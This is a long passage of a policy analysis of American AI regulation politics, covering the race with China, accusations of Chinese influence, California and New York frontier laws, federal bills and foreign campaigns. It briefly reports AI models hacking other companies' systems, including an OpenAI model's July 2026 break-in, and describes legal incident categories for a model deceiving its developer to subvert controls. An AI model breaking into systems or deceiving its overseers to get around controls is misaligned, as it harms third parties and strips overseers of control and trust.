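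How much a rule would shrink America's lead over China depends on the kind of rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies are eight months ahead. A rule requiring two months of testing would delay every release by two months, but companies could build the next model in the meantime, so the lead would drop to six months and stay there. A cap on computing power that made American progress a quarter slower would shrink the lead by three months every year and end it in under three years. The lead would last longer if Chinese progress slowed too, which it might, since Chinese developers learn from American models. The race argument is therefore much stronger against a cap or a long pause than against testing. Cruz ignores this difference when he presents the choice as outracing China or copying Europe.

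The best reply to Abiri is that even a short lead might be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. People who hold it expect AI systems eventually to do most AI research. Whoever reaches that point first would improve its AI faster than anyone else, so a small lead would grow, possibly into overwhelming military superiority. If so, past data on how quickly rivals catch up would be a poor guide. The paper quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as accepting that such a turning point is plausible, even though he has described the AI race as a dangerous fiction.

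However, the doctrine also assumes that the winner can control the AI it has built. Someone who doubts this has no reason to want any country to build it first. Much of the disagreement in Washington over the race is therefore about whether such AI can be controlled, a technical question that knowing more about China would not settle.

Abiri's case against the second assumption is weaker. He argues that good rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage innovation, but acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. A car maker can still sell cars under an emissions standard, whereas a developer that fails a safety test might not be allowed to release its model. On the third assumption, he argues that deregulation would leave societies more exposed, in the near term to cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda, later to biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody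 can control.

Abiri argues that each country's deregulation encourages the others to deregulate. His Chinese example is Beijing's July 2023 rules for generative AI. The final version dropped the draft's licensing requirement but kept security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". So competition may have loosened the rules that slowed Chinese companies, but it did not loosen political control. Abiri admits that the evidence for Beijing's motives is circumstantial, and a government that wanted only economic growth might have made the same change. His account fits international talks better, because each side can openly refuse limits there that might bind it more tightly than its rival.

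### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. Abiri puts the training cost at $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, but adds that the full cost of development was probably much higher. DeepSeek also used H800 chips, which American export controls restricted.

The release did not cause the administration's turn against AI regulation. The Republican platform had promised in 2024 to revoke Biden's order, and Trump did so as soon as he took office. The companies' rhetoric also predates the release. In December 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on television that the United States had to lead because its adversaries would use the technology.

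People drew conflicting lessons from DeepSeek's model. In an essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Amodei insisted that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution thought the controls might be speeding China up by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Abiri took DeepSeek as proof that no lead lasts and concluded that it was pointless to give up safety for one.

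DeepSeek's release may have changed Google's position. On 4 February 2025, two weeks after the release, Google published a blog post saying that democracies should lead in a "global competition" over AI, and it dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons. The timing fits, but a large company probably does not abandon a pledge like that within two weeks, and Google also had a new administration to please. DeepSeek's main effect was probably to make it harder to argue that America had a big enough lead to slow down. That would matter most to legislators like the 35, who were already afraid of falling behind.

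### China as an example of restraint

Supporters of regulation have tried to make China an argument for their side by pointing out that it has AI rules too. The clearest attempt was a public discussion on existential risk from AI that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held at the Capitol on 29 April 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) lists the speakers as Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and, by video link, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, two of the scientists behind China's AI safety association.

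Sanders asked Xue what China was doing to regulate the risks. According to the transcript in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, Xue described a flexible system. He said regulators act quickly and fix the gaps later, work with companies instead of treating them as adversaries, and avoid heavy punishment where a nudge might work, unless the public is in clear danger. He mentioned laws on data and cybersecurity, the 2023 rules on generative AI and voluntary commitments by companies, and said the system still had weaknesses.

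That answer refutes the claim that China has no rules. It would do less to satisfy the 35 conditional members, who want to know whether China will limit its most capable systems, because little of what Xue described would do that. Cruz could even have quoted him in favour of light regulation. Scholars are similarly divided over the Chinese example. Madeline Carr complained in September 2026 that Americans treat China as a difficult country that will be the last to join a system of rules others must build first, although it already has an extensive system of its own (Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*). Abiri, by contrast, cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks China's lenient regulation may give its companies a short-term advantage.

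Few legislators, if any, appear to have named Chinese rules as a reason for changing position. In September 2026 seventeen senators, including Cantwell, asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on frontier models, with technical means of checking that both sides complied. They gave recent safety incidents as their reason and did not mention Chinese law in the passages published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Amodei told senators in 2023 that a pause would help America's adversaries. By September 2026 he was asking governments to slow AI down, though Chinese regulation does not seem to have changed his mind. His plan began with independent evaluators inside companies and ended with agreements with China, an order Carr objected to.

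### Safety as a way to win

A more popular tactic is to accept that America is racing China and argue that safety will help it win. IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) reports that in June members of both parties warned the country could lose its advantage unless it strengthened safeguards. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, makes this case to conservative audiences. In PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said the United States could improve safety without losing to China.

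John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, made a similar argument in September. He said Congress could put guardrails around the more serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead" (*Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026)). This was a notable concession, since his party's president was calling fear of AI a hoax. But his condition is hard to meet, because almost any effective rule will slow someone down a little.

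The Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper went further in November. According to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026), he wants to race China but regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes, and he suggested that AI may not need "unlimited" self-improvement. Under the dominance doctrine, self-improvement would make a lead permanent, so someone who believed the doctrine would find it hard to agree to limit it unless China did too. Hickenlooper seems to mean a more ordinary race, for markets and influence.

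### Does the race argument cause positions?

At a rally in Washington on 15 September 2026, Sanders and Steve Bannon both demanded tougher limits on AI. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party first and regulate at home afterwards (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Despite their differences on China, both supported restraint at home and disliked the technology companies' power.

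Competition with China probably does not explain why some opponents of regulation hold their position. Zuckerberg's notes cited China as a reason not to break up his company, an issue unrelated to frontier AI. A fair test is whether someone who cites China against safety rules also accepts the costs of competing with it. Mitt Romney, a former Republican senator, thought the government was failing this test. KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race* reports that he wrote in November 2026 that the United States had skipped safeguards to stay ahead of China while "we sold China the very chips they'd need". That is a strong point against officials who supported both skipping safeguards and selling the chips, though the government did tighten one rule on chips that month. It does not apply to Anthropic, which favoured strict export controls and whose chief executive had opposed a pause.

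Politicians rarely mention China on some issues, such as child safety. Tegmark told the April panel that it made no sense to allow chatbots to harm young people "because China" (Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026)). The race argument is weak here, since a chatbot that befriends teenagers adds nothing to military power or scientific research, and China itself restricts such products for minors. Concern for children also affected the fight over state laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned a compromise on the ban partly because she feared it would let technology companies go on exploiting children. The ban's defenders lost the vote overwhelmingly, although they had made the race with China the centre of their case.

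But the race argument is more than rhetoric, since politicians who want regulation work hard to answer it. Thune, Warner and Hickenlooper all promised that America would keep its lead under their rules. The argument has probably most affected which proposals seem respectable. Testing and incident reporting are easy to present as compatible with winning, but a pause is not, so supporters of a pause have to explain what China would do during one.

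Voters seem less worried than politicians about a conflict between stricter rules and an American lead. Majorities in the Change Research poll wanted both. More recent polls cover data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies need to expand. These polls measure worries about electricity bills and noise as much as views on AI risk, but they show whether talk of a race makes people willing to accept local drawbacks.

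| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, August 2025 | A data centre near the respondent | Registered voters evenly split |
| Heatmap, May 2026 | The same | 21% in favour, 71% against |
| Gallup, reported in June 2026 | Data centres in the respondent's community | 71% somewhat or strongly opposed |
| University of Pennsylvania, August 2026 | New data centres in the respondent's area | 61% opposed, up 12 points since February and March |
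| YouGov, August 2026 | Whether new data centres are good or bad for the country | 24% very or somewhat good, 47% bad |

The YouGov question comes closest to the race argument because it is about the country rather than the neighbourhood. About twice as many people still answered "bad" as "good". Only 33 percent of Republicans answered "bad", compared with 60 percent of Democrats, and those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement were more likely to answer "good", at 45 percent. The race argument may be persuading the president's supporters, or they may simply be adopting his position.

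### Accusations of Chinese influence

As local opposition grew in 2026, some supporters of the industry began to blame China. In May the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was funded by foreign "dark money". Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who was investing in a huge data centre in Utah, claimed that his staff had found two Chinese "cells" there by looking at internet addresses. He named a small non-profit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a consultancy that works for Democratic candidates. Both denied it. Brumfiel (2026) checked the non-profit's tax records for *The theory taking the rich by storm* and found revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in every year of the past decade. That is hard to reconcile with the millions of dollars in Chinese money that O'Leary reportedly alleged.

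Technology companies provided better evidence. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, that the company had banned. Users in one group posed as Americans and produced comments and pictures blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The other group attacked American tariffs. OpenAI thought that a private Chinese firm with provincial government clients probably ran the data centre accounts, and it found that the content had not spread meaningfully beyond the operation itself. OpenAI needs data centres and would gain from discrediting their opponents, so its conclusion that the campaign had little effect is more believable.

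Elon Musk's social network X said in August that it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted about AI and energy in a way that could manipulate the debate, according to *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026).

At a House hearing on 15 September, Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute accused American non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, a businessman living in Shanghai, of amplifying attacks on the AI industry. He said their work had affected 21 campaigns in 14 states and helped to delay or shrink about $23.6 billion of planned investment. He added that Chinese state media criticised American data centres while Beijing paid up to half the energy costs of its own (IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026)).

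Lyman's figures do not show how many of those projects would have failed anyway, and Singham's money is not necessarily the Chinese government's. Lyman also told the committee that "Americans have genuine concerns" about data centres. Some retellings were less careful about where the money came from. Bond (2026) is titled *China Spending Billions to Stop AI, Data Centers in U.S*, but when it cites Lyman's institute for more than $2 billion given to groups that want moratoriums, it describes the donors as "foreign billionaires", not the Chinese state.

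Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, accepts that Singham-funded groups may have helped to block data centres in one or two places, but finds the rest of the evidence weak. The polls support his view. Opposition to data centres had already reached 71 percent in May, and neither OpenAI nor X found anything large enough to cause a shift of that size. The opposition also extends beyond the left, where Singham's groups work. Collins (2026), in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*, reports that Republicans lead 55 percent of it.

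Officials acted on the theory despite thin evidence. In June the House energy committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing, and Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate (Nomani (2026), in *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*). In September two House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, urged the tax authorities to look into the non-profits (Nomani and Mizell (2026), in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*). That month the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals in public activities, even demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, interpreted this as a threat to opponents of AI.

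Such accusations can affect the debate even if they are false. An American politician who can link a critic of AI to Beijing may benefit from the kind of backlash that Gruffydd-Jones found among Chinese citizens. So far the tactic has not worked on data centres, which people can judge from their own electricity bills. Opposition to them rose in the Pennsylvania poll during the months of the accusations.

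Loss of control is a more abstract danger, and people who warn about it often work openly with Chinese scientists, which makes them easier to attack. Before Sanders's panel in April, Fox News correctly reported that Xue chairs an expert committee backed by a Chinese ministry. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for including Chinese scientists at all. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones (Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026)).

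## Have foreign laws and campaigns changed American AI politics?

Americans who want limits on AI can point to an existing foreign law, the EU's AI Act, and some of the groups that campaign alongside them began abroad. California and New York now have frontier AI laws that resemble the EU's code of practice. This is probably due more to what AI companies were already doing, and to experts who advised both the EU and the states, than to legislators copying the EU. Congress is considering three serious proposals. Some American politicians have listened to foreign campaigners, but there is little sign that the campaigners have changed votes.

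### Two routes for a European rule

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Anu Bradford, the law professor who named it, described two routes. Companies may apply the stricter European rule everywhere because that costs less than running two versions of a product. Legislators elsewhere may also copy the European text or its main ideas into their own law.

The EU's privacy law is the standard example of a foreign law spreading through companies. Multinational firms often found it more efficient to adopt European-style standards across their operations than to manage different privacy rules in each country, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* This can also make it easier for other countries to copy the law. A firm that already pays to meet the European rule has less reason to fight a similar bill at home, because it loses little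 if the bill passes and may gain if domestic competitors then have to pay too.

With AI, the strength of the effect should depend on what the law requires. A developer trains a model once, and the safety tests it runs for Europe serve equally well for America. But it can release a product in one market before another, and officials in California learn nothing from an accident report sent only to EU regulators. The company route should therefore work better for safety testing than for incident reporting.

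Similar laws can also arise without one side copying the other. Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) contrasts the Brussels effect with experimentalist governance, a theory in which the AI Act is one approach among several and regulators interact in a more cooperative and open-ended way.

### California, New York and the EU compared

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), written for AI company staff, compares California's law with the EU code. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, covers both state laws and the EU code.

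| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation that triggers the safety duties | 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties only for firms with revenue above $500 million | The same, after amendment | 10^25 operations |
| Safety framework | Write, publish and follow one | The same, in more detail | Write and follow one, with no duty to publish it in full |
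| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Disclose whether anyone did it | The same | Required, with exceptions |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection | No protection in the act | Signatories promise not to retaliate |

California requires developers to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft, and handle risks from models they use only internally. It doesn't specify how safe the models must be, but developers must follow what they wrote, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. The EU code is more prescriptive. It names four risks that signatories must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. California's list is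 similar but leaves out manipulation, and its law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The EU code also recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release.

The rules on incidents differ more. Under the EU code, companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, including harm to fundamental rights or the environment. In California, most reportable events involve actual injury or a catastrophe. If a model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the break-in would probably count as a serious breach under the code. California would not require a report unless, for example, the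 model had also deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

California requires more public disclosure than the EU does. Large developers must publish their frameworks and, with each new model, a summary of the risk assessment and of any role outsiders played in it. They may redact trade secrets, and they send assessments of models used only internally to the state's emergency services office in confidence. The law firm Freshfields notes that the EU relies more on documents that companies submit to regulators.

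California and New York took none of the EU law's distinctive features, such as its lower threshold, its rules on manipulation or its required outside evaluators, so their legislators were probably not copying Brussels. New York copied California instead. Its original bill used different definitions, obligations and penalties, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's SB 53. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect".

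The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the laws of three states are together moving American regulation towards something like the EU's AI Act. That may be right about the direction, but it doesn't show that Europe caused the change.

### What California's legislators gave as their reasons

The timing also makes it less likely that SB 53 simply copied the EU code. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had proposed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It already required safety protocols, and the legislature passed it in August, before drafting of the EU code began at the end of September. SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill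 too burdensome.

Some of the influence ran from the United States to other countries. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify frontier models. According to CSIS, this became a benchmark for the Europeans then negotiating the AI Act. Safety frameworks began with the companies. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to write their own.

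Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and set up a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis for legislators, describes the new bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. Wiener described it the same way at the committee's hearing on 11 September, and nobody there mentioned Europe, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led group that sponsored the bill, said SB 53 would be the first legislation to hold companies to their safety promises, although the EU's rules for general-purpose models had taken effect the month before. The Commission could not yet enforce those rules.

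*Empires of Exceptionalism*, published by ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, says the AI Act was "a source of inspiration – or even some form of peer pressure" for Californian legislators. This may be true of the general mood in Sacramento, where everybody knew that Europe had legislated, but the record of SB 53 does not support a stronger claim.

European ideas could still have reached California through people, and a hearing would not reveal this. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the working group's report and was vice-chair of the EU working group on transparency. Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047, and soon after its veto he began chairing the European group on reducing technical risks. Such experts resemble what Haas called epistemic communities, networks of experts who influence policy. Many of the same companies and non-profits also lobbied in both places.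 CSIS concludes that the two sets of rules evolved together rather than being exported from Brussels.

European influence is more plausible outside frontier AI. Early in 2025, more than a dozen states were working on laws against discrimination by automated systems, for example in hiring. Hyperdimensional's *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* called them "strikingly similar" to the AI Act. News From The States reported that the Act inspired some American legislators who wanted broad consumer protection. But the United States already had laws against discrimination in hiring and lending, so these legislators also had a domestic model.

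### Did compliance in Europe soften the companies?

By mid-2025 most frontier developers had signed the EU code or said they would, with Meta the main exception. They had thus agreed to write safety frameworks and reports on their models, and most were already publishing such documents, though inconsistently, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Wiener used this in the hearing, saying of the large laboratories, "They've all made those commitments, which is great," though he did not say which commitments he meant. He described his bill as asking them to be transparent about it.

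The companies were milder than they had been in 2024. Anthropic supported SB 53, and the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes OpenAI and Meta as giving soft support while warning about a patchwork of state laws. Trade associations that technology companies belong to still opposed the bill or asked for changes. When the committee's vice-chair asked why the large platforms had not taken a position, Wiener said he could not speak for them.

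But supporters of SB 53 had also changed the bill to meet objections. They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law would cover. The committee then passed the bill by 12 votes to 1.

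Meta had refused to sign the EU code, yet its opposition softened about as much as OpenAI's did. That suggests the weaker bill mattered more than European compliance, although the comparison is imperfect because the AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the code.

OpenAI also used European compliance as an argument against new state rules. In a letter quoted by PYMNTS, it recommended avoiding "duplication and inconsistencies" between state requirements and those of similar democratic regimes, and pointed to its plan to sign the EU code. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that California's law lets officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's own. The law has no such provision for European standards, but it does require developers to say how their frameworks take account of "international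 standards".

### The three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major plans for regulating frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

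| Proposal | Main feature | Compared with EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations check developers, with no binding federal safety standards | Less prescriptive about safety |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Stricter, since the EU requires no approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, liability, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Stricter, since the EU code has no limit on the pace of development |

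The wording of the FRONTIER Act suggests California's influence. The July version, summarised in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), defines critical incidents to include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside an evaluation designed for that purpose, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". California's law has almost the same clause, while the EU code's list of reportable harms has no equivalent. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, left out deception, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Federal drafting therefore moved closer to California's law on this point within a few months.

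The stricter proposals have American precedents too. Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's approval process would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House considered reviewing models before release, and in June it set up a voluntary system to give the government early access. The SAFE AI draft includes rules on liability, an approach the European Commission dropped in 2025 when it withdrew its proposed AI liability law.

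The sponsors' explanations are also domestic. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support the earlier draft, according to LawAI. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) says he spent four years learning from experts, companies and researchers, and notes that many of the companies and workers are in California. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". Beyer cited recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts", and Maloy, the only Republican of the three, stressed that Utah could still set its own safeguards. None of the three mentioned a foreign law.

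The sponsors' silence about European regulation is only limited evidence that it didn't influence the July bill, because praising it would have helped the bill's opponents. Congressional staff could have studied the EU code closely without mentioning it. But the bill's text and the sponsors' statements both point to American sources.

### "European" as an accusation

Opponents of AI regulation have used Europe as a warning for years. At a congressional hearing in May 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said American innovators could be "squeezed between the so-called Brussels Effect" and a "Sacramento Effect" of excessive state rules. The title of a Hyperdimensional article similarly presents state laws on discrimination as the EU AI Act arriving in America.

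At the same hearing, Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, said the EU had passed its law to prevent the kind of patchwork that American states were creating. Opponents of state laws can therefore criticize the EU's rules as too heavy while praising the EU for having a single set.

Labeling an AI bill European works much like Putnam's "negative reverberation", in which foreign pressure provokes a domestic backlash. The American government's attacks on European technology law have probably made the label more damaging. Wiener may have kept calling SB 53 a "light touch" bill because he feared the label, although the veto of his previous bill is a more obvious reason.

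However, the accusation has not stopped frontier AI bills. Opponents did not use it in the September 2025 hearing on SB 53. Two of the three federal proposals are stricter than the European rules in important respects, and a Republican has put her name to one of them. Comparisons with Europe probably hurt bills about everyday uses of AI, which resemble the AI Act, more than bills about models that break into computer systems.

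### ControlAI and PauseAI

ControlAI, a London-based non-profit, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. It briefs legislators individually and asks them to endorse a public statement about the danger, an approach it has brought to Washington. By the group's count, more than 100 British parliamentarians had given their support by December 2025. A public signature is better evidence of a legislator's position than a meeting but, as with the open letters, it does not show a change of mind. British support is also not evidence of how members of Congress would vote, since they face different parties, lobbyists and voters.

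PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and wants an international treaty to pause the development of the most powerful systems. Its American counterpart, PauseAI US, is a separate organisation run by Americans that holds protests and encourages people to contact their representatives. This makes it more a branch of a transnational coalition than a source of foreign pressure. A senator who hears from it is usually hearing from constituents, which helps in a country suspicious of foreign influence. In August 2025, PauseAI also put pressure on Google from outside the United States by organising a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments when it released a new Gemini model.

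On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled the bill closest to what ControlAI and PauseAI want. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It goes further than the treaty to pause advanced AI that Sanders had demanded eight days earlier. Both groups had made their demands long before, so they could have influenced the bill. But the American-based Future of Life Institute had called for a similar ban in 2025, Sanders had heard directly from scientists, and the summer's incidents had alarmed many people. Crediting ControlAI or PauseAI with the bill would require evidence that Sanders or his staff took the idea from them.

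Legislators sometimes say what prompted a bill. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act "responds directly" to the July 2026 statement by employees of leading AI companies, which had more than 1,300 signatures by then. The bill would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track how far AI systems can develop their successors. The statement passes the test of domestic use more clearly than anything from the foreign campaigns. The employees had expert knowledge, many of them worked in America, and their chief executives had also signed.

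American groups also made demands that closely matched the later proposals. On 16 September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate. It asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Two months later the SAFE AI outline proposed federal safety requirements and strong government oversight, and Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling". The coalition may have influenced the sponsors, or both may have reacted to the same incidents. Either way, foreign campaigners were pressing for change in a debate where large American organisations were already asking for nearly everything in the draft.

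### The Vatican

Pope Leo XIV, who was born in Chicago, made AI a theme of his papacy from the start. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. He connected this with Leo XIII, whose name he had taken and who had responded to the industrial revolution.

The Vatican has advantages that a campaign group lacks. There are Catholics in both parties and in every congressional district, and the Church's bishops in America can speak as Americans. In June 2025 the leaders of several committees of the American bishops' conference sent Congress ethical principles for AI. Attacking the pope is also risky. In November 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen mocked a message from Pope Leo asking AI developers to exercise moral discernment, then deleted his post after criticism.

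JD Vance, a Catholic convert, provided the clearest evidence that senior American officials were paying attention to the Church on AI. In May 2025 he said that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI and that the Church was, but he also doubted that America could pause if China did not. The administration continued to oppose state AI laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge them in court. Vance's praise therefore meets the test of domestic use only weakly, because he accepted the Church's authority on AI without adopting a policy it had asked for.

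The Church may matter more to voters and legislators who already have doubts about AI but dislike regulation. If so, religious conservatives would have come to support limits on AI after hearing their clergy argue for them. The growing number of Republicans who worry about AI is consistent with this idea, but concern about children and jobs could explain it just as well.

### British tests of American models

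Britain's AI Security Institute influences the American debate mainly through its tests. American developers give it access to their models, sometimes before release, and often describe its findings in the safety documents they publish. In November and December 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published joint tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. American legislators and journalists can therefore read results from a government body that doesn't sell the models and is independent of the American government.

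The British institute may also have helped to make government testing seem normal. The United States announced its own institute in the same week of 2023 as Britain, so it did not just wait to copy Britain's results. The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI but kept it. By mid-2026 CAISI had agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. The SAFE AI Act would make this voluntary testing mandatory and put government evaluators inside the companies. That proposal is closer to British practice than to the EU code, which relies on the companies and the outside evaluators they hire.

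Timing and resemblance are therefore consistent with British influence on American testing, but the case is weak on the other two tests. The sponsors of the SAFE AI draft did not mention Britain when they announced it, and CSIS attributes the administration's growing interest in testing to Mythos, a new American model. It is fairer to say that Mythos prompted Americans to act, and that British testers provided evidence and a working example.

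The British institute's position also depends on American consent. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to block people who were not American citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. An order like that could shut out foreign testers even if the company wanted their help.

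## Did the Trump-Xi meetings of 2026 make new AI policies possible at home?

Foreign laws and campaigners can give American legislators arguments, but only the Chinese government can offer them restraint on China's part. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time, while their officials bargained over tariffs, farm goods and aircraft. These meetings should have been the likeliest place for synergistic linkage to work on AI, because the two governments had so much to trade. They produced a dialogue on AI and a plan for a channel to report incidents, but they do not seem to have made possible any AI policy that opponents at home had been blocking.

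### Beijing in May

In mid-May Trump made the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. Just before the trip, an American official said the administration wanted to see whether the two countries should "establish a channel of communication on AI matters", Axios reported.

The commercial results were large. China agreed to buy 200 Boeing jets and $17 billion of American farm goods, and to reopen its market to some American meat, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *China to buy $17 billion in agricultural goods, 200 Boeing jets* (2026). The two governments also set up a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts, and a Board of Investment. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described the trip as delivering for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry".

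The leaders did much less on AI. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", but no standard guardrails exist, as Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* pointed out. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said chip export controls had not been discussed, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

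The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would hold talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the following week that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. In June, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) noted that Beijing had announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the American government had issued no similar statement.

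### AI joins the trade talks

The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had told Bessent to lead. According to the Asia Society, Bessent had a long-standing interest in AI, although the Treasury does not usually have a major role in AI policy. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade talks with the United States, led the Chinese side.

The two men met in New York on 20 September, three days before Xi's state visit to Washington began. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried the official Chinese report, which is almost entirely about economic matters and mentions AI only in its last sentence. The American side said more about AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bessent's team proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national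 security.

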